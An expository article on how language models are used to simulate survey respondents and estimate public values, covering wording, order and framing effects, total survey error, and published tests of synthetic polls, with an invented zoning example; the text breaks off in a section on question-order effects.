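# Wording, Order and Framing Effects When Language Models Are Used to Measure Public Values

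## How language models are used to estimate public values

Model-based value elicitation means estimating what a public wants or values from a language model's output, alone or together with answers from people. In the simplest form, a researcher writes short descriptions of people, prompts a model to answer survey questions as each of them would, and counts the answers. Each description yields one simulated respondent, and a set of these respondents is called a silicon sample or synthetic sample. In other versions, several models talk to each other, or a model helps a real group write a joint statement. In all of these versions, the result depends partly on how the issue is worded.

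Take a city that is thinking about changing its zoning. An analyst could ask a simulated public "Should the city allow small apartment buildings on streets that now have only houses?" or "Should the city end single-family zoning?" Both questions are meant to describe the same policy. Suppose the analyst simulates three groups of residents and the model gives these probabilities of a yes (the numbers are invented):

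| Group | Share of residents | Yes, "allow small apartment buildings" | Yes, "end single-family zoning" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renters | 30% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Younger homeowners | 30% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Older homeowners | 40% | 0.40 | 0.34 |

When the groups are weighted by size, the first wording gives 52.6 percent yes and the second gives 46.9 percent. The difference in wording turns an estimated majority for the change into a majority against it, even though the residents, model and policy are the same.

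The probabilities can move like this because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced silicon samples, illustrates this with the phrase "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. In a survey, the model receives the description of the resident and the text of the question as one string, and any word in it can shift the odds of a yes. The simulated resident has no opinion on zoning that the analyst could look up without asking a question.

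### Where the method came from

In a paper circulated in September 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contained many biases, each tied to a kind of person. They argued that a researcher could select among these biases by describing the person in the prompt. Most earlier discussion of bias in language models had treated it as one property of a whole model. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the model's patterns matched those of real subgroups.

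"Out of One, Many" created one simulated respondent for each real participant in several large US surveys and compared the two on three tasks. One was to list four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans, and another was to report a presidential vote. In the third, the model had to supply one answer in a twelve-question interview, given the other eleven. The team judged the match good enough for researchers to explore hypotheses on these "silicon samples" before paying for human ones. They also proposed using the samples to pilot different question wordings, which works only if the model reacts to wording roughly as people do.

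The paper had more than 1,300 citations by 2025, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on language models in survey research and found that applied work clustered in three areas: developing questionnaires, classifying text and simulating respondents.

### Making a simulated survey, step by step

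The work starts with choosing a population. Internet users, who wrote much of the training text, are not a cross-section of any electorate, so a researcher who let GPT-3 invent its own voters would get a skewed set. Argyle and colleagues took their people from the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, and wrote one description per respondent: 4,270 of them for the 2016 election. If b is a description and q is the question text, the estimated share of yes answers is

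share(q) = Σ P(yes | b, q) × P(b), summed over all descriptions b.

This sum gives the zoning percentages above. The borrowed list of respondents supplies P(b), so it corrects the mix of people but does not address q, which is in the other term.

Next, researchers write the persona prompt, which describes the person the model is to answer as. This means they make wording choices before they ask any questions. For the word lists, Argyle and colleagues filled in a first-person template: "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." They always put ideology first and age last, and left out anything the respondent had not reported. They also turned the survey's numbers into words, describing a respondent aged 40 to 60 as "old" and one with an income between $50,000 and $150,000 as "middle-class".

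Some persona prompts are much longer because they include a long interview with one particular person or that person's earlier survey answers. A simulated respondent that copies one person in this way is called a digital twin. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for creating digital twins that contains answers from over 2,000 people to over 500 questions.

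The researcher then inserts the question. In the vote study, this was an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, "In 2016, I voted for". In the twelve-question study, it was an interview transcript in which the interviewer listed options and the model supplied the reply. The persona in that format consists of earlier questions and answers, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the effect of who the respondent is from the effect of the preceding text.

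Researchers usually get an answer from a model in one of two ways. The first is to have the model generate text and record it. This involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most likely answer, while at 1 it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. Argyle and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. The second way is to read the next-token probabilities directly, without sampling, as Argyle and colleagues did for votes. Some researchers don't simulate individuals and instead ask the model what percentage of a group would pick each option.

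Parsing turns this output into data. For votes, researchers added up the probabilities of "Trump", "trump", "Donald" and similar variants, did the same for the opponent, and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. For the word lists, they used pattern-matching code, made some repairs by hand, and counted only the first four entries. A newer technique, Semantic Similarity Rating, places a free-text answer on a rating scale by measuring how closely it resembles the reference statements that someone must write for each point. PyMC Labs developed the technique with Colgate-Palmolive, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

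A parsing rule can magnify a small wording effect. To match the either-or form of the human data, Argyle and colleagues counted any simulated respondent with a probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote and the rest as Democratic. Under the same rule, renters and younger homeowners in the zoning table both exceed 0.50 with the first wording, and yes gets 60 percent. With the second wording, only renters do, and yes gets 30 percent. The rule turns a shift of five or six points in the probabilities into a shift of thirty points in the reported result. A temperature near zero would have much the same effect.

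Finally, the analyst weights the answers if the list of people does not already match the population, and reports a percentage. That percentage is specific to the configuration, which is the combination of model, settings, persona prompt, question text, answer format and parsing rule. The name for the result is disputed. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US pollsters' professional body, prefers "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples". *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method attempts to estimate what specified people would say and is not a sampling design.

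### Four uses

Some vendors now sell survey samples made up entirely of simulated respondents. Rothschild and colleagues consider this particularly risky because nothing ties the output to real people's answers to the question being asked.

Language models can also fill gaps in human data, for instance where a survey reached too few young people in rural areas. Pollsters have long used statistical models to estimate opinion in small groups. Those models have assumptions written out in equations, whereas a prompted language model extrapolates in ways that are hard to inspect. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that in March 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people, so nearly a quarter of the "respondents" were simulated. If the agents and the people react differently to the question's wording, a reader who sees only the total cannot separate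 the two reactions.

In simulated deliberation, several model agents with different persona prompts exchange arguments and then vote or state a view. The simulated focus group is the version that has drawn campaigns' interest. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who worked with a team on rules for when a party may rely on simulated focus groups. The team advises against using them to learn how voters make sense of politics. It tolerates them for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding on an alliance. The wording problem extends beyond the opening question, because each agent's message becomes part of the prompt for the next.

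A different use of language models is to help real people deliberate. A model summarises what participants have said or drafts statements that the group might endorse, and the participants judge the drafts. The values come from the participants, but the model influences the wording of what they accept or reject.

Survey designers also use simulated respondents to test a questionnaire before giving it to people. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, describes this as iterating on a questionnaire "at the speed of code". This testing may determine which wording the public sees, but it does not produce an estimate of public values.

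### Who uses and sells it in 2026

*Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) finds several "hot startups" and hundreds of research papers devoted to using language models to estimate public values, though Recht admits to being baffled by the idea. The largest sums have gone to market research. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Simile, a company in Palo Alto, raised the money in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. By then, the pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Aaru, a competitor valued at $1 billion, has simulated New York City's mayoral primary. Its cofounder Ned Koh tells clients "Do not trust us" in his pitch, according to *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026).

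Established pollsters are also working with simulated respondents. Gallup is building banks of AI agents with Simile and comparing them with its human panel. YouGov has launched Parallax, which gives panel members AI twins and has real members check the output. Ipsos has partnered with a Stanford laboratory to build and validate panels of twins. These accounts come from the companies' own announcements, which are good evidence of commercial interest but of little else.

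Pew Research Center does not create or model synthetic public opinion, according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026). In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude from Pew's own tests that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. The site 50+1 (2026) excludes synthetic polls from its collection. One case it cites is a March 2026 Axios story that presented Aaru's output as a finding about American adults. Axios later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm (Tangermann, *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*).

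Language models appeal to political campaigns because polling people takes time, respondents and money. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade magazine for campaign professionals, imagines a campaign manager asking a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. Academics have tried the method on elections too. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic respondents in polls before the US midterms. Governments might also use simulated opinion, and eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes a framework that the Collective Intelligence Project is developing to check it against the real distribution of views.

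Researchers use language models to estimate public values largely because surveys are expensive. Fewer people answer surveys than before, which makes each answer more expensive, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026). Gligorić puts the cost of one four-week survey at $20,000. Argyle and colleagues spent $75 on the 15,626 queries for their vote study, about half a cent each, and $1,532 on the final runs of all three of their studies. The saving is smaller compared with online panels, which remain fairly cheap, and largest for people who are hard to reach. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models simulate these people worst.

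Testing twenty versions of a question would strain most human survey budgets, but it costs a few dollars with a silicon sample of simulated respondents. An analyst can use these tests to find out how much the result depends on the wording, or to find the wording that produces the result they want.

### Five ways a question can move its answer

The zoning question can illustrate all five kinds of effect.

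| Effect | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording effect | Different words for what is meant to be the same question change the answers | "Allow small apartment buildings" or "end single-family zoning" |
| Question-order effect | Earlier questions change the answers to a later one | A question about rising rents comes just before the zoning question |
| Option-order effect | The order of the answer options changes the answers | "Oppose" stands above "support" in the list |
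| Equivalence framing | Logically identical options appear in different terms | "90 percent of streets stay as they are" or "10 percent of streets change" |
| Emphasis framing | The presentation makes some considerations stand out over others | An introduction about housing costs, or one about neighbourhood character |

The categories overlap at the edges. Equivalence framing is the strictest test, because anyone can check that the two versions mean the same thing, and neither gives the respondent a new fact that would justify a different answer. With emphasis framing, a change of answer may be sensible, because the introduction about housing costs might remind a resident of something that matters to them. Ordinary wording effects lie in between, because the two zoning questions are not equivalent for residents who do not know what single-family zoning is.

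Whether any of this counts as error depends on what the survey is for. Recht asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. If the city will hold a referendum with "single-family zoning" printed on the ballot, a forecast should use those words and reproduce their effect on voters. A measurement of what residents value should be about the same under either wording. When the two wordings give 52.6 and 46.9 percent, the analyst so far has no reason to prefer either estimate.

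## Total survey error and what it means for simulated respondents

The zoning analyst has to work out what could be wrong with each figure before choosing between 52.6 and 46.9 percent. Survey researchers use a standard framework called total survey error, which divides the difference between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to measure into named sources of error. Robert Groves and colleagues set out the best-known version in the textbook *Survey Methodology* (2009).

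### Bias, variance and the two sides of a survey

An error in this sense need not be anyone's mistake. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the framework to data from online platforms, defines error as the difference between the value obtained and the true value, and bias as systematic error. The rest is variance. If researchers could run the same survey many times with fresh samples, the results would scatter around their own average, and variance measures that scatter. Over all these imaginary repetitions, the average squared error is

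mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a poll's results are 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, and its square root, about 3.6 points, is the typical size of the error. Halving the standard deviation only reduces this to about 3.2 points, because the 3-point bias is unchanged.

Groves and colleagues divide the sources of error into two sides. The representation side concerns who answers. Coverage error arises when the list researchers sample from leaves out part of the public, and sampling error arises because they question only some of the people on it. Nonresponse error arises when the people who refuse, or skip a question, differ from those who answer. Researchers then weight the data to correct for these problems, and any error in the weighting is adjustment error.

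The measurement side concerns what the answers mean. A question lacks validity if it measures something other than the intended concept, as when a question about zoning policy measures people's feelings about their own house. Even when a question is valid, people misunderstand it, guess or shade their answers. Groves and colleagues call this "measurement error", which is also the name for the whole side. *TED-On* calls it "response error", so "measurement error" can refer to the whole side. The last type, processing error, occurs when someone codes or records an answer wrongly.

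Wording effects are a form of measurement error, so the margin of error printed under a poll, which covers only sampling error, does not include them. *Linking Administrative Data* (2017) criticizes the public and the media for fixating on that margin, although survey methodologists regard questionnaire design, data collection and nonresponse adjustment as the major sources of error in many surveys. It also warns that total survey error can rarely be reduced to one number. Computing a bias requires knowing the true value, so in practice researchers use the framework as a structured way to review what might have gone wrong.

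### Where each source sits in a simulation

Each source has a rough counterpart among the steps of a simulated survey.

| Source | In a survey of people | In a simulated survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The address list omits some residents | The list behind the personas omits some residents, or the model never produces answers like theirs |
| Sampling | Another random sample would give another percentage | Another draw of personas, or of answers at a temperature above zero, would give another percentage |
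| Nonresponse | Residents decline to take part or skip the question | The output is a refusal or lacks an answer; the human survey behind the personas also missed people |
| Adjustment | Weights fail to restore the true mix of residents | The same, for instance because the population shares are out of date |
| Validity | The question captures something other than the concept | The same, and the persona prompt may omit what matters most to the person's view |
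| Response | Residents misunderstand, guess or shade their answers | The model's answer probabilities differ from what the described people would say |
| Processing | A coder or a program records an answer wrongly | The parsing rule misreads or drops an answer, or turns 0.52 into a full yes |

A simulation can appear to have almost no nonresponse. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), researchers scheduled 9,000 answers from language models, and 8,911 were valid. The others were 70 malformed outputs, 12 technical failures, 5 answers with an item missing and 2 with impossible values. None was a refusal. No pollster gets usable answers from 99 percent of the people approached. But the four groups with notably low validity all consisted of older respondents simulated by one model, DeepSeek, under one of the study's three framings. A framing can therefore change who is missing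 from the data as well as what the rest answer, and an analyst who treats the rows of the table as separate problems would miss this.

Another drawback of a near-perfect response rate is that the simulation supplies opinions for real residents who would have said "don't know" or hung up.

Coverage is hard to judge from a list of personas, because a good list does not guarantee a good range of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used two surveys of US residents, with 2,594 and 5,453 respondents, and represented each person by their answers to 100 questions. The test measures how far each real respondent is from the nearest simulated one, relative to the distances between real people. All six models left real respondents without a close match, according to the summary in *Answering the persona, not the person*. In the main settings, they also did worse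 than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the percentages of humans who gave it. Because that baseline draws an answer on abortion without regard to the answer on religion, it does not simulate coherent people.

### Whether the framework applies without human respondents

In a task force report for the pollsters' association AAPOR, Rothschild and colleagues raise a basic objection to any table like the one above. They write that eliminating human respondents is "basically outside the bounds of total survey error", because the framework was built around the human respondent. AAPOR's executive council commissioned and accepted the report, but the opinions in it are the task force's own.

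The objection has some merit. Sampling theory assumes that each person has a known chance of being selected, but a model's answers have no such chance. "Response error" also assumes that someone has an answer and reports it inaccurately. Simulated respondents also create problems that the framework doesn't cover. For example, a model may have been trained on the results of the poll it is supposed to predict, in which case a good score reflects memorization.

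The framework still works as a checklist whenever the target is a human quantity. The share of the city's residents who would say yes to the zoning question is a fact about people, so an estimate of it can be wrong by some amount, whatever produced the estimate. Each row of the table is a possible source of that error. Rothschild and colleagues use the framework this way. One of their premises is that total survey error still applies if researchers adapt it to systems that are opaque and change unpredictably. They also use its categories to suggest that filling gaps in human data with synthetic responses could reduce coverage and nonresponse error but increase processing error.

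Researchers have extended the total survey error framework beyond questionnaires. *TED-On* applies it to traces of behaviour on online platforms, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes an extension to training data for machine learning models. For simulation, Sen and colleagues (2026) built TS2E, a version that attributes error to the stages of designing a simulated survey. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that, in their trial on votes in the 2024 US election, the choice with the strongest and most consistent effect on performance was whether the persona included attitudes such as party identification and ideology.

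The total survey error framework is a useful checklist for simulated respondents, but the theory behind the margin of error does not apply to them. The framework also cannot settle whether asking people matters for its own sake. Pew Research Center expects that AI may come to imitate real answers more accurately, but it still holds that the point of polling is to ask real people about their views, which would be a reason to poll them even if simulated answers had no error.

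### Splitting the error in two

The framework locates wording on the measurement side, but it does not separate a model that copies people's sensitivity to wording from one that adds its own. A little algebra does. Let h(w) be the percentage of residents who would say yes if an accurate survey put wording w to all of them. Let m(w,c) be the percentage that the simulation reports for the same wording under configuration c. The analyst also declares a wording set, meaning a list of wordings that all count as acceptable ways to ask the question, and μ is the average of h(w) over that set. Then

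m(w,c) − μ = [h(w) − μ] + [m(w,c) − h(w)]

The term h(w) − μ is the human wording effect, which a faithful simulation copies. The term m(w,c) − h(w) is the model's own error. The equation only adds and subtracts h(w), so it holds for any model and any question.

Here is the zoning example again, with invented results for the human residents. The two wordings make up the whole set, so μ is 53.

| | "Allow small apartment buildings" | "End single-family zoning" |
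| --- | --- | --- |
| Human result, h(w) | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Simulated result, m(w,c) | 52.6 | 46.9 |
| Human wording effect, h(w) − μ | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Model error, m(w,c) − h(w) | −2.4 | −4.1 |
| Total, m(w,c) − μ | −0.4 | −6.1 |

With the apartment wording, the simulation's total error is only 0.4 points because two larger errors happen to offset each other. The model understates support by 2.4 points, while the friendlier wording raises the support real residents report by 2 points. With the single-family wording, the two errors have the same sign and add up. An analyst who picks a wording because its total error was small last time may have picked one whose errors happened to cancel.

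The same table shows whether the model reacts to wording as people do. Residents' answers shift by 4 points between the two wordings, and the simulated answers shift by 5.7. The extra 1.7 points is the difference between the two model errors. A simulation can therefore be badly off and still reproduce a wording effect perfectly, if its error is the same for both wordings.

A model that produced 53 percent under both wordings would estimate μ with a total error of zero, but it would not reproduce the effect of wording on the residents' answers. Its estimate would also be 2 points too high as a forecast of a referendum that uses the single-family wording.

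The human wording effects average to zero over the whole wording set because μ is the average across those wordings. This leaves the average model error, here −3.25 points, which is the model's shared bias, the part common to every wording.

μ depends on the declared set of wordings, so a set full of favorable wordings gives a favorable μ. The algebra does not require residents to hold a true opinion independent of wording. It does require h(w), which has to come from real people. Without some human answers, the analyst sees only the simulated results and cannot tell whether the 5.7-point gap reflects the city or the model.

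The letter c also covers many choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* compared 66 configurations in one of its studies, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt and the persona information. An analyst choosing among those configurations has 66 candidates for m(w,c) for each wording.

### Why a large simulated sample does not help much

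Thousands of cheap simulated answers make the sampling margin of error tiny. If a simulation produced 10,000 answers and 55 percent were yes, the standard error would be √(0.55 × 0.45 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point, and the usual 95 percent margin would be about 1 point either way.

Suppose the simulated result varies across acceptable wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the analyst has chosen one of these wordings more or less arbitrarily. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation from sampling and wording is √(0.5² + 6²), or 6.02 points, almost all of it from wording. A margin of error that includes both would be nearly 12 points either way, and generating a million answers instead of 10,000 would not noticeably narrow it.

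Spreading the same 10,000 answers over nine wordings reduces the error far more. If the analyst draws the nine independently from the wording set, the standard deviation of their average is 6/√9, or 2 points, but the shared bias does not change. If that bias is 4 points, the typical error falls from about 7.2 points with one wording to about 4.5 with nine, and adding more wordings cannot bring it below 4.

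Independence matters here. An analyst who asks a language model for nine paraphrases will probably get sentences that resemble each other, and their results will tend to err together. If the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the average of k wordings is

6 × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 4.5 points instead of 2. Averaging over nine near-copies then reduces the error less than averaging over two independent wordings would.

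The 6 points are invented, but Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) described severe sensitivity to prompt wording in real simulations. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, they tested 18 models against a large US election survey and also reported substantial differences in performance between models.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study by the company Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, but the error only fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had all been sampling noise, it would have fallen to about 2.2 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

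### How far simulated polls miss

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published the most prominent test of simulated polling, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). Smith and colleagues used digital twins to test whether AI-generated data can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins did poorly overall and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew separately examined timely and topical questions, how the twins express certainty and factual knowledge, and how the results change from one AI model to another.

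Because each digital twin copies a particular person, this design should give the simulated and human samples much the same mix of people, so most of the difference between them should come from measurement. Swapping the AI model while keeping the questions fixed shows how much the results depend on the model. Comparing twins with people on one wording shows the model error for that wording, but not whether the error would persist under another wording or how much of it comes from the persona prompt, the answer format or the parsing rule. The comparison also cannot detect coverage or nonresponse error in the human poll, because it uses the poll as the standard.

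Verasight has also tested simulated respondents. The firm sells access to human panels and so has a commercial interest in showing that synthetic ones fail, but its results are mixed. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) recall that their first test came within about 4 points on frequently asked political questions. The error averaged 10 points for subgroups and could reach 30 for the smallest. The overall figure was good partly because errors in different groups cancelled out. In the digital-twin tests, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. It missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

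Memory could explain this pattern as well as skill could, since the press constantly reports Trump's approval rating. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns therefore tested a model on election results it could not have read about. They drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states from a detailed population table, which they had calibrated to the 2024 election result and to Pew's figures on party identification. They had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate each persona's probability of voting for each candidate, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. They then compared these forecasts, and polling averages from the same date, with preliminary returns.

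| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Spread left after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row is not in Verasight's report but follows from the formula for mean squared error, because 8.3² − 5.7² is about 36, whose square root is about 6. In squared terms, the shared lean makes up nearly half of the synthetic forecasts' error and about a third of the polls'. It also accounts for about two thirds of the gap between them, and using more personas per state would not have reduced the synthetic forecasts' lean.

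Fourteen races are too few for one more correct winner to mean much. The comparison also mixes errors from the two sides of the framework. The forecasts erred most among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. An analyst cannot tell from these errors whether the model gave those personas the wrong preferences or the population table gave them the wrong weight in the electorate.

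One study counts against a blanket claim that simulation fails. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade press article, describes a study led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University. It compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people in the UK, and found that the platform's results closely matched those from human panels. Some of the services were opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and such panels have their own coverage errors. The platform therefore has a small model error relative to those panels, but its error relative to the British public may or may not be small.

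### Personas that determine too much

Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while Verasight's Senate personas understated them, though they got the direction of most right. A November 2026 study suggests how both could happen.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès sampled 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They wrote a persona from each respondent's recorded attributes, including personal values, and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions as that person. They compared the models' answers with the respondent's own.

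Among the real people, the attributes in the persona accounted for 19 percent of the variation in answers. The other 81 percent was differences between people with the same attributes, plus noise. Persona-driven variation was 2.4 times as large in GPT-5-mini's simulated answers as in the human answers, and 3.2 times as large in Gemini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
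| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation due to the persona, as a share of human variation | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variation due to the persona, as a share of the source's own variation | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with the average answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of independent dimensions in the answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

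The two correlation rows show why simulated polls can look good overall and fail for individuals. A simulated answer is closer than a real person's answer to what is typical for a profile, and it has little to do with the particular person behind the profile. An average over many people can still be accurate because it depends mostly on typical answers, but estimates that depend on how people within a group differ will be poor. An analyst who uses simulated answers to estimate the spread of opinion within a group is likely to underestimate it and could, for instance, plan a human survey that is too small.

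Over-determination can make group differences too small as well as too large. Suchecki and Florès find that the models' own version of the typical answer for each profile exaggerates some differences between personas and shrinks others. They also find that each model shifts all its answers by its own amount, which is a shared bias in the sense above. So Pew and Verasight, which used different models, personas and questions, could both be right.

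Running each persona several times recovered little of the missing variety in this study. The variation between runs was only 12 percent of the human variation that the persona left unexplained. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that two runs for one persona agree less often than one person answering the same question twice. Both findings can hold because real people with the same profile differ a lot from each other, while each of them is fairly consistent. Adding random noise to a model makes each simulated person less consistent without creating stable differences between them. To address this, *Latent-Predisposition Personas* gives personas stable differences in outlook and then reduces the noise in each one's answers.

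The most important finding for wording is that the persona attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answers. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, against a third among people. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the strongest attribute, the second-strongest took its place in 13 of the 15 questions. If a model matches the question to the nearest attribute in the persona, rewording the question could change which attribute it matches. "End single-family zoning" might match a persona's home ownership, while "allow small apartment buildings" might match the same persona's age of 28 and worries about rent. Wording effects produced this way need not resemble those in people. This explanation is a guess, because the study varied the personas and not the questions.

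## How wording, order and framing change human answers

The zoning example assumed that real residents' answers would shift by 4 points between the two wordings. Measured shifts in people range from undetectable to more than 40 points. Researchers measure these shifts with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample receive different versions of a question. Because the split is random, any difference in answers beyond chance comes from the question.

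### Changing a word

In an early wording experiment, published in 1941, Donald Rugg had half of the respondents asked "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half asked the same question with "forbid" instead of "allow". Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the share of opponents should have been the same for both versions. But 62 percent said no to allowing the speeches, and only 46 percent said yes to forbidding them. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested this and twelve other psychological findings with 6,344 participants at 36 sites, and found a larger gap than Rugg had.

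The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran dozens of such experiments in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, 65.8 percent of Americans said that a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion should be "allowed to speak". When the wording was "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7 percent agreed.

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated the "freedom" experiment in *Lack of replication or generalization?* (2022), using random population samples totalling 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding the word raised approval by 2.8 points in the United States and by 3.5 to 8 points in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. It had no significant effect in Denmark, France, Iceland, Norway, Sweden or the United Kingdom. Silber and colleagues argue that the word raises approval only where people especially value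 freedom. How much people valued freedom predicted the size of the effect in the eight countries where a survey had measured it, but this is weak evidence because the model fitted three predictors to eight data points. The effect also averaged 3.8 points in countries whose national anthem mentions freedom and 0.2 points in the others.

Approval without the word was already between 79 and 94 percent in these countries, which left less room for an increase than in 1974. Whatever the explanation, the wording affects people differently in different countries, so a simulation of Danes that reproduced the American effect would introduce an error.

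The largest well-documented effect comes from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans run by NORC. Interviewers name national problems and ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Since 1984 the survey has given random parts of its sample different names for the same item (Smith, 2006). Tom Smith's earlier article, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reported the first results. In 1985, 64.7 percent said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while 19.3 percent said so about "welfare". Across surveys by several organizations, support for more help averaged 39 percentage points higher for "the poor" than for "welfare". The gap remained in 2014, at 62 percent for "the poor" and 19 percent for "welfare" (AP-NORC, 2020).

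Smith tested two explanations for the difference. Answers to both versions were about equally related to racial attitudes, so the difference could not be explained by "welfare" being a code word for race, as some scholars had proposed. The other explanation was that "welfare" also brings to mind waste and fraud. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely than others to say their taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to say so. The link between opposing welfare spending and thinking taxes were too high appeared in four of the six surveys Smith checked, but not in 1985. Smith concluded that the two terms measure slightly different things.

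The welfare effect is widespread, but its size varies between people. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) analyzed 20,783 answers from 1986 to 2010 and found the effect even in the fifth of the data where it was weakest. *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) attributes about half of the variation in the effect between people to political orientation and almost a quarter to education. The label affects Republicans' answers more than Democrats', according to an analysis by Green and Kern that *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) summarizes.

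In June 2024, however, YouGov asked 1,105 Americans about either "government welfare" or "government assistance" and found no significant difference in their answers. The margin of error was 3.5 points for the full sample, which implies about 7 points for a difference between two halves, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but is very unlikely to have missed one of 40 points. But YouGov's questions differed from those in the earlier experiments. They were about who receives benefits and how well the programs work, and the alternative to "welfare" did not mention the poor. Sympathy for "the poor" may produce much of the classic gap, in addition to dislike of "welfare".

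Small wording changes also make it hard to track opinion over time. In August 2025, 54 percent of Americans said the government spent too little on "assistance for those in need", according to AP-NORC's *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025). That is 8 points below the 2014 figure for "assistance to the poor". Without a split ballot, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from a change in opinion and how much from the new wording.

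### Statements and sequences

Many questionnaires present a statement and ask whether the respondent agrees. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent agreed. Another group got the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57 percent agreed. A survey that used only one of these statements would have found a clear majority for the side that statement took. If both figures hold for the whole public, at least 60 + 57 − 100 = 17 percent would agree with both statements, even though they contradict each other. The tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content is called acquiescence.

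Earlier questions can matter as much as the words of the current one. In September 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice president, were honest and trustworthy. Half the sample heard about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

| Said he was honest and trustworthy | Asked first | Asked second |
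| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

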